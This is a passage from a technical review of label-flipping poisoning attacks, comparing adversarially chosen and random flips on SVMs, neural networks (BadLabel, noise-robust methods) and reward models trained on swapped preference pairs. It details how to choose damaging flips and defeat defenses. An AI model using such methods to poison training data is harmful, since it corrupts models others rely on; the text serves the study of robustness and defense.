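| Data set | Clean error | Damage at 10% | At 20% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
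| Spambase | 6.8 | 9.9 / 12.5 | 17.1 / 25.1 | 30.9 / 38.7 |
| Wine | 1.5 | 10.8 / 10.8 | 26.2 / 27.7 | 40.8 / 48.8 |
| Skin | 8.3 | 15.1 / 7.3 | 14.6 / 23.5 | 30.9 / 36.3 |
| Banknote | 1.9 | 7.4 / 8.6 | 18.3 / 20.4 | 30.1 / 51.6 |
| Ember | 41.1 | 6.0 / 11.0 | 4.4 / 11.9 | 11.5 / 12.8 |
| Australian | 12.2 | 3.9 / 7.5 | 7.5 / 21.7 | 18.4 / 42.3 |

On Skin and Ember, the gradient search did less damage at a budget of 20% than at 10%. Worst-case damage can't fall as the budget grows, because an attacker may leave part of the budget unused, so the search must have missed flips at 20% that would have done more damage. The difference between the two searches reaches 23.9 points on Australian at a budget of 30%, so a gap based on the gradient search alone would have been far too small there.

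The reruns also gave lower errors than the original experiments. For the same attack on logistic regression at the same 30% budget, Zhao and colleagues reported errors of 47% on Australian, 52% on Spambase and 41% on Skin, while the reruns gave 30.6%, 37.7% and 39.2%. The original errors may be higher because those experiments kept the best of 50 runs. Whatever the cause, a published gap can shift by about 15 points depending on how an experimenter runs the same search.

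*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) reports results for RBF SVMs. One of its data sets, Moon, has two features and 500 training examples. Flipping the labels of the examples farthest from a linear classifier's boundary did 1.1 points of damage to the SVM at a budget of 5%, 6.8 at 10%, 14.5 at 15%, 19.7 at 20% and 25.1 at 25%. Alfa-tilt did more damage at the smaller budgets, 2.9 points at 5% and 8.2 at 10%.

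For handwritten 1s and 7s, the flips were drawn at random from the examples with the largest weights in the SVM. The damage was 1.8 points at a flip rate of 5%, 7.2 at 10% and 25.1 at 25%.

### A correction that helps only against random flips

Biggio and colleagues proposed an SVM that corrects its kernel matrix for label noise. The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attacked this SVM with ALFA and found that it withstood random flips, but that adversarially chosen flips still damaged it greatly.

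Bal and colleagues report figures for adversarially chosen flips. They set the correction's noise rate to the true share of flipped labels, which favors the defender.

| Data set | Budget | Ordinary SVM | Corrected SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | None | 96.8% | 94.0% |
| Moon | 5% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| Moon | 10% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Moon | 25% | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| 1s and 7s | None | 99.2% | 98.7% |
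| 1s and 7s | 10% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| 1s and 7s | 25% | 74.1% | 71.2% |

The corrected SVM did better in only one of these rows, Moon at a 25% budget, where the damage was 24.7 points with the correction and 25.1 without it. A method that reduces the damage from random flips but barely changes the damage from chosen flips widens the gap between them. Good results under random noise are therefore poor evidence that a classifier will withstand an attacker.

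### How small training sets affect the numbers

The ten data sets of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert show how the results change between 100 and 300 training examples. The table gives the share of labels that must be flipped to reach an error of 50%, averaged over the data sets, and the median of the ten ratios.

| Training examples | Linear: random | Linear: chosen | Median ratio | RBF: random | RBF: chosen | Median ratio |
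|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.6% | 28.9% | 1.4 | 17.5% | 8.0% | 2.3 |
| 200 | 41.6% | 26.5% | 1.6 | 26.9% | 11.0% | 2.5 |
| 300 | 42.5% | 25.1% | 1.8 | 31.9% | 12.6% | 2.7 |

The ratio grows with the training set for both kernels. Random flips do less damage in larger sets because more of them cancel out, as the theory of random noise predicts. Chosen flips become slightly more effective per percentage point of budget with the linear kernel, and less effective with the RBF kernel, though their decline is smaller than that of random flips.

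A small sample can therefore make an RBF SVM look easier to ruin with a few flips than it is, but it can also understate how much more damage adversarially chosen flips do than random ones. The evidence that attacks weaken on larger training sets came from attacks that also alter features, and these results on linear classifiers do not support extending it to label flips. But 300 examples is still very few, and the trend may not continue on larger sets.

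Accuracy fell much less in one larger experiment. Bal and colleagues trained an RBF SVM on 20,000 film reviews and flipped the labels of examples that a language model's gradients marked as influential. At a budget of 40%, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 85.8%. The larger training set is one possible explanation. Another is that the SVM's features came from a language model already fine-tuned on the reviews, so they may have separated the classes well. A third is that ranking examples by gradient is a weaker attack than a search that retrains the SVM.

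### How perfect knowledge affects the numbers

Xiao and colleagues assume in their searches that the attacker knows the training data, the kernel and the regularization. Zhao and colleagues measured what happens when the attacker is wrong about the model. They computed flips against five kinds of model at a budget of 30% and trained other models on each set of flipped labels. The table gives the resulting accuracy of a linear SVM. A *least-squares SVM* replaces the hinge loss with a squared penalty, and a polynomial kernel, like the RBF kernel, allows curved boundaries.

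| Flips computed against | Australian | Spambase | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 40% | 45% | 56% |
| Logistic regression | 55% | 54% | 57% |
| Least-squares SVM | 53% | 53% | 46% |
| SVM with polynomial kernel | 67% | 74% | 90% |
| SVM with RBF kernel | 82% | 83% | 94% |

An attacker who assumes a different linear model loses at most 15 points of damage, while one who assumes an RBF kernel loses most of the damage. Based on the clean errors that Vasu and colleagues report for logistic regression, a linear model's clean accuracy is about 88% on Australian, 93% on Spambase and 92% on Skin. Flips computed for the RBF kernel would then do about 6 points of damage on Australian, 10 on Spambase and none on Skin, even with 30% of the labels wrong, and random flips might do as much.

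Wrongly assuming a linear SVM weakens the attack less than wrongly assuming an RBF SVM. Flips computed against a linear SVM lowered the accuracy of an RBF SVM to 49% on Australian, 55% on Spambase and 58% on Skin, compared with 55%, 54% and 38% for flips computed against the RBF SVM itself. A gap measured with perfect knowledge is therefore a fair estimate for a less informed attacker who guesses a linear model, but it can be far too high for one who guesses a nonlinear model.

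An attacker with perfect knowledge of the target classifier may still not find the most damaging label flips. On the Skin dataset, flips computed for a least-squares SVM reduced the linear SVM's accuracy to 46%, ten points lower than flips computed for the linear SVM itself did.

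## Measuring the gap on neural networks

Random label flips often do little damage to neural networks, even at rates that would ruin a linear model. Adversarially chosen flips do more damage, but the measured gap ranges from about 4 to 54 percentage points within a single study, depending on the data, the flip rate and when training stops.

### Random labels in the majority

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones. For each correctly labeled image, they added α images with random labels. The random labels came from all classes, so some were right by chance. With α = 100 on MNIST, 11 of every 101 labels were right on average, and each wrong digit got about 10. A *convolutional network*, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in an image, still classified 91%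 of the test images correctly. A single-layer (linear) network reached only about 40%.

Larger networks also tolerated random labels on harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one, which makes about 82% of the labels wrong. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels for each correct one ranked the right class among its top five for 70% of the test images.

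Networks train on small batches of examples and average the gradients within each batch. In a batch of 128 with α = 100, only one or two examples carry a label that is guaranteed to be right. The gradients from the random labels point in different directions and roughly cancel, leaving a weak but consistent signal from the right labels. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, fell as the noise rose. Rolnick and colleagues tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the best, so their figures are for a well-tuned learner.

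Their design never removes a correct label, but flipping labels in place does. They found that losing correct labels hurts more than gaining wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the convolutional network needed 2,000 correctly labeled images at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. At α = 10, the training set has 22,000 examples, and 82% of the labels are wrong. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so flipping 82% of its labels in place would probably leave this network above 90%. At α = 50, 88% of the labels are wrong, and a training set with 10,000 correct labels has 510,000 examples. MNIST is much smaller than that, so flipping 88% of its labels in place would not leave the network above 90%.

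Rolnick and colleagues also tested wrong labels that favored certain classes, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to the result for uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. But the wrong labels depended only on the image's class. An attacker can instead concentrate flips on a group of similar images, where wrong labels can form a majority even if they are rare in the training set as a whole.

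### Small budgets without a search

At a budget of 3%, the damage from flips chosen without a search can be too small to measure. The table shows the damage, in percentage points, that Lu and colleagues found when they added relabeled copies of training images. The last column shows the damage from their own attack, which alters the images but keeps the correct labels.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Damage, relabeled copies | Damage, altered images |
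|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 |
| MNIST | Three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 5.54 |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so 0.01 points of damage is one image and 0.16 points is 16 images. Retraining the same network from different starting weights could easily change the accuracy by that much. Only the damage to logistic regression is clearly larger than chance variation.

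Lu and colleagues conclude that neural networks resist label flips, but they tested only flips that follow a fixed rule. The last column also doesn't show how much more damage a search for harmful flips would do. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, lost 5.38 points more when attacked with altered images than with relabeled copies, but this difference is not a damage gap, because the stronger attack flips no labels.

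Their results also give a reason to distrust measurements made on small training sets. Earlier work had found the back-gradient attack, which alters images as well as labels, effective against networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images. When Lu and colleagues ran it at 3% against the full training set, it did 0.37 points of damage to the three-layer network and 0.09 to the convolutional one. This fits their finding that such attacks weaken as the training set grows, though that finding may not hold for attacks that only flip labels.

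### How BadLabel chooses its flips

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, extended label-flipping attacks from linear models with two classes to deep networks with many. Their search needs one training run on the clean data. It keeps a score for every combination of image and class, which starts at 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. After each *epoch*, or pass through the training set, it updates the scores by

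z ← z − 0.1 ∇_Y ℓ(Y, f(X)),

where Y holds the correct labels, ℓ is the training loss and ∇_Y is its gradient with respect to the labels. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ Yⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to class j. Its gradient for class j is −log pⱼ, so the update simply adds 0.1 log pⱼ to that class's score. The search then normalizes the scores of each image.

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a frog a probability of 10⁻² for "cat" and 10⁻⁶ for "truck". The update lowers the score for "cat" by 0.46 and the score for "truck" by 1.38. After 120 epochs, the class with the lowest score is roughly the one the network gives the lowest probability. The search selects the images with the lowest minimum scores, up to the budget, and relabels each with its lowest-scoring class.

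The result resembles the farthest-first rule for SVMs, since it flips examples that the clean classifier gets right with high confidence. It also specifies the new label, which the SVM rule doesn't need to do because there are only two classes. The search never trains a network on flipped labels, so it can't measure how flips reinforce or cancel each other, and a search that used more compute might well find more damaging flips.

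### How the gap depends on when training stops

Zhang and colleagues flipped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Their random baseline always changes a flipped label to a different class, so random and adversarial flips change the same number of labels at each rate. They also tested *instance-dependent noise*, in which the chance of a flip depends on the image and is often higher near the decision boundary.

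The next table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of an 18-layer residual network with ordinary training at its best epoch. The last two columns give the gap between BadLabel and random flips in percentage points, first at the best epoch and then averaged over the last ten epochs. Clean accuracy cancels out of the gap.

| Data | Flipped | Random | Instance-dependent | BadLabel | Gap, best epoch | Gap, last ten |
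|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 85.2 | 85.4 | 76.8 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 79.9 | 78.9 | 58.8 | 21.1 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 69.8 | 69.0 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 43.0 | 55.3 | 17.8 | 25.2 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 61.4 | 70.1 | 56.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 51.2 | 62.5 | 35.4 | 15.8 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 38.8 | 53.2 | 17.7 | 21.1 | 10.0 |
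| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 19.9 | 45.8 | 6.0 | 13.9 | 5.1 |
| MNIST | 20% | 98.7 | 93.3 | 87.8 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| MNIST | 40% | 97.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 | 23.1 | 19.0 |
| MNIST | 60% | 97.1 | 53.8 | 45.7 | 51.4 | 12.8 |
| MNIST | 80% | 77.7 | 34.5 | 23.9 | 53.8 | 6.4 |

BadLabel did more damage than random flips in every row, but the gap depends heavily on when training stops. With 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped, the gap is 30.2 points at the best epoch and 5.8 points at the end of training.

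Most of this change comes from the drop in accuracy under random flips. With 40% random flips on CIFAR-10, accuracy peaks at 79.9% and then falls to 64.8% as training continues. With BadLabel, it falls only from 58.8% to 55.7%. Stopping early therefore prevents much of the damage from random flips but very little from adversarially chosen ones.

Under random flips on CIFAR-10, the accuracies at the end of training are 82.6%, 64.8%, 41.4% and 17.2%, close to the share of labels that are still correct (80%, 60%, 40% and 20%). A network that has memorized its training labels probably gets a new image right about as often as similar training images are labeled correctly. Final accuracies under BadLabel are similar, at 75.3%, 55.7%, 35.7% and 13.4%.

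Zhang and colleagues pick the best epoch by its accuracy on the clean test set, so the larger gaps apply to a learner with trustworthy data for deciding when to stop. Someone who trains to the end without such data should expect the smaller gaps, and much more damage from random flips.

The matched-damage ratio also depends on when training stops. If both runs stop at their best epoch, BadLabel at 20% does as much damage on CIFAR-10 as random flips at about 46% (interpolated between the measured rates), a ratio of 2.3. At the end of training, the ratio is 1.4. On MNIST, the ratio is 3.5 at the best epoch and 1.8 at the end of training. The highest possible ratio for ten balanced classes at a 20% budget is 4.5.

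Other training choices can move the random baseline just as far. At 80% random flips on MNIST, the network in the table had 77.7% accuracy at its best epoch and 22.3% at the end. The convolutional network of Rolnick and colleagues reached 90% with 82% wrong labels and about a third as many training images. The two studies differ in architecture, learning rate and length of training, so it is unclear which choice matters most. A gap computed from chosen flips in one study and random flips in another could be wrong by tens of percentage points.

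Whether instance-dependent noise does more damage than random flips depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 it did less damage at every noise rate, on MNIST it did far more, and on CIFAR-10 the two did almost equal damage at rates up to 60%. An experimenter therefore can't use it as a substitute for either random flips or BadLabel.

BadLabel also worked against a network other than the one that chose the flips. Zhang and colleagues used the residual network to create the flipped labels for CIFAR-10, then trained a 40-layer DenseNet, which connects its layers differently, on them. The DenseNet reached accuracies of 77.2%, 57.5%, 39.9% and 16.5% at the four rates, all within about 1.3 points of the residual network's. At least between these two convolutional networks, an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model could do almost as much damage by choosing flips with a surrogate model trained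 for that purpose.

The experiment's lowest flip rate was 20%, or 10,000 wrong labels on CIFAR-10, so the results can't confirm the paper's warning that a small number of malicious flips poses a significant threat. The attack may also be far from the worst case. When 20% of the labels could be flipped, searches against small SVMs raised the error to almost 50%, while BadLabel left the residual network with an error of 23%. The SVM problems had only two classes and 500 training examples, so part of this difference may come from the data and the models.

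### Wrong labels that the network learns first

Networks usually fit correct labels before random wrong ones, because correct labels follow patterns that many images share, while the network has to memorize each random wrong label. In the first epochs, the wrong labels therefore have higher losses, which a learner can use to find many of them.

BadLabel reverses the order. Zhang and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, the wrong labels tended to have lower losses than the right ones after five epochs. By the tenth epoch, the two groups were almost indistinguishable.

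They attribute the harm to clusters of wrong labels far from the class boundaries. If many similar images of frogs are all labeled "truck", the wrong label forms a pattern that the network can learn as quickly as a correct one. The way the search works probably adds a second cause. It flips the labels of the images that the network classifies most confidently, so the remaining correct labels are on harder images. Those images would have higher losses early in training even without any flips.

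Because of this reversal, filtering out high-loss examples can increase the share of wrong labels in the training set. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong and a filter keeps the half of the training set with the lowest losses. If the wrong labels all have the lowest losses, they make up 80% of what the filter keeps. The real loss distributions overlap, so the share would be lower than 80%, but it could still be above 40%.

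### Noise-robust training

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 training methods designed for noisy labels. Several use losses to find wrong labels. Co-teaching trains two networks that select examples for each other. DivideMix splits the training set by loss, treating low-loss examples as correctly labeled and high-loss examples as unlabeled. The table gives best-epoch accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, followed by the gap between BadLabel and random flips at three flip rates.

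| Method | Random, 40% | Instance-dependent, 40% | BadLabel, 40% | Gap at 20% | Gap at 40% | Gap at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.9 | 78.9 | 58.8 | 8.5 | 21.1 | 30.2 |
| Co-teaching | 84.8 | 73.4 | 56.8 | 8.8 | 28.0 | 43.8 |
| DivideMix | 95.1 | 85.8 | 58.4 | 11.4 | 36.6 | 66.4 |
| PGDF | 96.1 | 85.8 | 61.5 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 60.6 |
| ProMix | 97.0 | 91.3 | 48.4 | 2.5 | 48.6 | 65.9 |
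| SOP | 95.6 | 83.3 | 66.3 | 11.2 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| Robust DivideMix | 94.8 | 89.7 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 17.8 |

At 40% and 60%, all 11 existing methods had a larger gap than ordinary training. They removed much of the damage from random flips but little or none from BadLabel. At 40%, seven of the 11 did worse against BadLabel than ordinary training. The kernel correction for SVMs failed the same way, because it also assumed errors fall evenly over the examples.

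ProMix is an exception at a 20% flip rate, where it reached 95.0% accuracy against BadLabel, only 2.5 points below its result for random flips. Its accuracy fell to 48.4% at a 40% flip rate, so testing only at 20% would have made it look almost immune to BadLabel.

With 80% of labels flipped by BadLabel, DivideMix reached 6.9% accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The method had learned to give the wrong answer on many images it could otherwise have guessed correctly.

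The gap can also be negative, meaning that the chosen flips do less damage than random ones. On CIFAR-100 at a rate of 20%, RoG, a method that fits a statistical model of each class to the network's internal features, ended training with 70.6% accuracy under BadLabel and 66.7% under random flips. The most damaging set of flips can't do less damage than an average random set, so there must be flips that harm this learner more than BadLabel's do. Zhang and colleagues chose the flips using an ordinary network and never adapted them to the methods they tested. An attacker who searched for the most harmful flips against each method might do more damage to all of them.

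The last row of the table shows *Robust DivideMix*, the BadLabel paper's own defense. After a short period of training, the method changes each label slightly in the direction that raises its loss. The losses of BadLabel's wrong labels rise more than those of the correct labels, which makes the two groups easier to separate. The method then trains on a small set of trusted labels and treats the other images as unlabeled.

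Its small gaps depend on the defender knowing a good deal about the attack. Zhang and colleagues set the size of the change, a hyperparameter, to 0.2 for ordinary noise on CIFAR-10, but to 0.8 for BadLabel at 40% noise and 1.0 at 60%. If the defender keeps 0.2, accuracy against BadLabel drops from 86.7% to 70.3% at 40% noise, and from 76.5% to 45.3% at 60%. The gaps would then be 24.5 and 49.0 points, both larger than with ordinary training.

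### Flips chosen anew in every round

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested much smaller budgets, starting at 5%. Their attacker chose new flips in every training round using the gradient-alignment rule, and the random baseline had the same limits. They trained softmax regression and a two-layer network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with six runs per setting. Chosen flips lowered accuracy substantially more than random flips at the same budget.

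An earlier version of the paper reports that two kinds of attack on ten-class softmax regression lowered accuracy by 10 to 19% when they could flip 5% of the labels. One pushes training away from the clean gradient, and the other steers the weights towards those of a model trained with every label shifted to the next class. The gap between chosen and random flips is this drop in accuracy minus the drop that random flips cause.

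The results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation that reached about 10 points with ten classes and about 2 points with two classes. When the standard deviation is 10 points, the average of six runs has a 95% interval of about ±10 points, so it gives only a rough estimate of the loss. Results varied more for the attack that only opposed the clean gradient than for the one with a target.

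The flipping rule comes from a linear model, but it also worked against the two-layer network. The last layer of such a network is a linear model whose inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so the attacker can score each label by its effect on the last layer. The proof that the rule is the best choice for a single round doesn't cover the earlier layers. The flips change those layers' weights too, so a better rule for the whole network may exist.

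El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that, for the same number of flips, an attacker can do more damage by choosing from more examples than by flipping a larger share of a few. At a budget of 5%, an attacker who controls half of a batch of 64 images can pick the three most useful of 32. If the images' scores are normally distributed, those three average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, while three images assigned at random would average only the mean.

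With ten classes, even an attacker who controls only three images has an advantage over random flips, because the attacker picks the most harmful wrong class for each image. The attacker can also leave a label unchanged if changing it would help the learner.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi warn that differences in image scale can also narrow the gap between chosen and random flips. The rule multiplies an image's features by the gradient, so images with large pixel values get extreme scores even if they do not point in an especially harmful direction. The revised version of the paper scales every image to the same length, while the earlier version left pixel values unchanged, so results from the two are not directly comparable.

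These figures cannot extend the BadLabel table to smaller budgets, because BadLabel and its random baseline fix their flips before training. Testing BadLabel at budgets of 1% to 10%, with the same networks and fixed random flips, would provide the missing results.

### Swapped preference pairs

The experiments above use images, but the same comparison applies to the *reward models* used to train language models. A reward model gives each answer a score r, and it learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. If answer a is better than answer b, the usual training loss is

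−log σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Swapping the pair reverses the sign of r(a) − r(b), just as flipping a two-class label reverses the sign of the margin, so a swap is a label flip. The damage is the drop in the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks correctly. The matched-damage ratio can be at most 50% divided by the budget, as with two balanced classes.

If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, training is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. The searches used on linear models then apply with one change. A constant added to every score cancels in r(a) − r(b), so an attacker can't shift the decision boundary by making one class more common and can only do damage by changing the weights.

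A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reward model has a single weight, on length, and the better answer in ten pairs is longer by 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 lines. The weight is positive as long as the differences in the unswapped pairs add up to more than those in the swapped pairs. The differences total 30 and the three largest add up to 14, so no three swaps can reverse the weight, and the damage gap is zero for budgets of one, two or three. If the two pairs with a difference of 5 and the two with a difference of 4 are swapped, the swapped differences add up to 18 and the rest to 12. The weight is then negative, so the model prefers the shorter answer and ranks all ten pairs wrongly.

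Four random swaps do only 10.5% damage on average, counting a weight of exactly zero as half the pairs wrong. The gap therefore jumps from zero to 89.5 points with the fourth swap. Real reward models have many weights, which should make the change less abrupt, but a test at one small budget could still miss a gap that appears at a slightly larger one.

Clean preference labels need more care than clean image labels, because people often disagree about which of two similar answers is better. Some of the original preferences may be no more reliable than their swapped versions. An experimenter can limit this problem by measuring damage on pairs that several people ranked the same way, and by reporting how often annotators disagreed about the training pairs before any swaps.

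## Finding out which flips cause the extra damage

A search for damaging flips produces a list of examples but doesn't show why flipping them does more harm than flipping random ones. There are three common explanations. The flipped examples may lie near the decision boundary, where a small shift changes predictions. They may have high *influence*, the estimated change in test loss caused by changing one training example. Or the flips may all push the model in the same direction, while random flips largely cancel out.

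The answer affects what a defender should check. If nearness to the boundary causes the damage, a second annotator should look at the hard cases. If a shared direction causes it, groups of easy examples with the same wrong label deserve more attention.

### The effect of a single flip

For logistic regression, a short derivation shows how much nearness matters. The penalty for an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m = y(w·x) is its margin and w is the vector of weights. (The model's constant can count as the weight of a feature that is always 1.) The gradient of this penalty with respect to the weights is

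−σ(−m) y x, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Flipping the label reverses the signs of y and m, so the gradient becomes σ(m) y x. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly

y x,

whatever the margin.

A flip removes a correct label, which accounts for σ(−m) of this change in the gradient, and adds a wrong one, which accounts for σ(m). The two parts are equal on the boundary, but at a margin of 4, removing the correct label contributes less than 2%. Deleting a confidently classified example therefore does almost nothing, while flipping it changes the gradient as much as flipping a boundary example with equally large features.

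Training had brought the average gradient to zero, and after the flips the weights must move to bring it back there. To first order, with n training examples, they move by

Δw = −(1/n) H⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over the flipped examples. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the average penalty curves in each direction. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, use the same formula, although their printed version lacks the minus sign.

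The average test loss changes by the test gradient times Δw. For one flipped example i, this is

(1/n) × the average over test examples t of σ(−m_t) y_t yᵢ x_tᵀH⁻¹xᵢ.

The effect of a flip depends on how well the flipped example's features align with those of the test examples, after H⁻¹ amplifies the directions in which the penalty has little curvature. The flipped example's margin does not appear in the formula. The test examples' margins do matter, through σ(−m_t), which is largest for examples that the model gets wrong or barely gets right, so predictions near the boundary are easier to change.

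Each training example contributes to the Hessian in proportion to σ(m)σ(−m), where m is its margin. This factor is 0.25 on the boundary and only about 0.018 at a margin of 4, so examples near the boundary do more to resist changes in the weights. Flipping a label changes m to −m, which leaves the factor the same, so flipping these examples' labels doesn't reduce that resistance until the weights have moved.

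The hinge loss used by SVMs gives nearness a limited direct role, because its gradient is −yx for margins below 1 and zero above.

| Margin before the flip | Gradient before | Gradient after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | −yx | 0 | yx |
| Between −1 and 1 | −yx | yx | 2yx |
| Above 1 | 0 | yx | yx |

A flip inside the margin changes the gradient twice as much as a flip beyond it, if the features are equally large. In a linear model, examples far beyond the margin often have larger features, which can offset the factor of two. The formula with H⁻¹ does not apply to the hinge loss, which has no curvature except at its corner. How far the SVM moves depends instead on the examples at a margin of exactly 1, as in the alfa-cr search.

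### Why flips in a shared direction add up

The formula for Δw adds one term for each flip, so the total depends on how closely the terms align in direction. For example, in least squares with half the squared error as the loss, a flip changes the gradient by 2yx, and H⁻¹ times the average of yx over the training set is the clean weight vector. Random flips therefore shrink the weights on average without changing their direction, so only the random variation in their total effect, which is of order √b for b flips, moves the decision boundary. If the chosen flips all push equally hard in one harmful direction, their combined push grows in proportion to b.

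High influence and a shared direction are overlapping explanations. An influence score compares every flip with the same test gradient, so the highest-scoring flips already tend to push the model in similar directions. The explanations differ when flips that each look harmful cancel each other's effect on the predictions, which happens even in models whose output scores respond exactly additively to flips.

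### Kernel ridge regression, where the effects add exactly

*Kernel ridge regression* fits the labels by least squares, using a kernel and a penalty of strength λ on complicated functions. Its score for a test input t is

f(t) = Σ aᵢ(t) yᵢ, with a(t) = (K + λI)⁻¹ k(t).

K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training examples, and k(t) contains those between t and each training example. The labels do not affect the weights aᵢ(t), so flipping label i changes f(t) by exactly −2aᵢ(t)yᵢ, regardless of the other labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use these weights for certificates. Their strongly regularized SVM has the same property if the absolute values in each row of the kernel matrix sum to at most 1/C, where C is the largest weight the SVM can give a training example.

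Let cᵢ = y_t aᵢ(t) yᵢ be the contribution of training example i to the correct answer at t. The contributions add up to the test point's margin m_t, and flipping a set S of labels leaves a margin of

m_t − 2 Σ cᵢ, summed over S.

No b contributions add up to more than the b largest, so these are the worst b flips for this test point. If fewer than b contributions are positive, the attacker should flip only the positive ones. A random flip removes twice the average contribution of m_t/n, or 2m_t/n, on average, so b random flips leave an average margin of (1 − 2b/n)m_t.

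The ten-point example is the case of a linear kernel with a vanishing penalty. These are the contributions to the prediction at +1:

| Training point | +5 | +4 | +3 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0.145 | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.118 | 0.109 | −0.091 | −0.082 | −0.073 | −0.064 | −0.055 |

The training points' contributions add up to the clean margin of 0.273. Flipping the label of the point at +5 removes 0.291, enough to change the prediction, while a random flip removes 0.055 on average. The worst flip therefore reduces this margin 5.3 times as much as an average one. The training point at +1, which coincides with the test point and is as close to the boundary as any other, has the smallest positive contribution.

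With more than two classes, the new label matters too. Relabeling an example from the predicted class to the runner-up narrows the lead by twice the example's weight, because the predicted class loses that weight from its vote total and the runner-up gains it. Relabeling it to any other class narrows the lead by only its weight. With ten classes, a random wrong label goes to the runner-up one time in nine, so it narrows the lead by 1.11 times the weight on average. Always choosing the runner-up therefore narrows the lead 1.8 times as much as choosing a random wrong label, even if the attacker picks the examples at random.

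### Distant flips under an RBF kernel

When λ is large, the weights are almost proportional to the kernel values. For an RBF kernel with γ = 0.5, the kernel value is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.14 at 2, 0.011 at 3 and 0.0003 at 4, so a flip far from the boundary affects nearby test points and hardly any others. With a linear kernel, the value grows as an example moves outwards, so a distant flip affects test points everywhere along its direction. Consistent with this, Xiao and colleagues found that flipping the farthest examples works well against linear SVMs but poorly against tuned RBF ones. The difference between the kernels depends on γ times the typical squared distance, and a very wide RBF kernel behaves almost like a linear one.

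Earlier work had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF kernel, whose value never exceeds 1, to make SVMs robust to altered data. Xiao and colleagues found that this bound doesn't help against label flips, because the attacker doesn't rely on extreme feature values. They add that well-placed flips may even bend a curved boundary more easily than a straight one.

### Damaging many predictions at once

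A set of flips must lower the margin at many test points to reduce accuracy, but a flip that lowers the margin at one point may raise it at another. In the ten-point example, flipping the label at +5 lowers the margin at +1 by 0.291 but raises the margin at −1 by 0.109.

The average margin over the test set is also a weighted sum of the training labels, so sorting flips by their effect on it finds the ones that lower it most. Those flips may do no damage, so knowing each flip's exact effect on the scores is not enough to find the set that lowers accuracy most. In the ten-point example, the pair that lowers the average margin most is +5 and −5, which is harmless, and the most damaging pair is +5 and +4. With four flips, the same ranking happens to find the most damaging set.

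A very narrow kernel poses a different problem, because the damage per flip is then the same everywhere. Each prediction is close to a majority vote among nearby labels. Suppose a share p of the examples in a neighborhood belongs to its majority class. To overturn the vote, the attacker must flip slightly more than p − ½ of the neighborhood's labels. Accuracy then falls from p to 1 − p, a loss of 2p − 1, or twice the share flipped. Near the boundary, p is close to ½, so overturning the vote takes fewer flips but also lowers accuracy less.

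In this idealized case, flipping 10% of the labels does about 20 points of damage if the attacker concentrates the flips enough to overturn every neighborhood they touch. The same number of random flips does almost no damage if the neighborhoods contain enough examples.

### Checking influence estimates against retraining

Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of training labels that would change one prediction if flipped. They estimated each flip's effect on the predicted probability, sorted the flips, and added up the effects until the estimated probability crossed 50%. They then retrained the model with those labels flipped. The models were logistic regressions on word counts or features from BERT, a pretrained language model, except for the loan data, which had numerical features.

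| Data | Test points with a set found | Sets that worked after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 61% | 80% |
| Film reviews, word counts / BERT | 100% / 100% | 72% / 73% |
| Essay grades, word counts / BERT | 77% / 76% | 52% / 51% |
| Hate speech, word counts / BERT | 99% / 99% | 87% / 87% |
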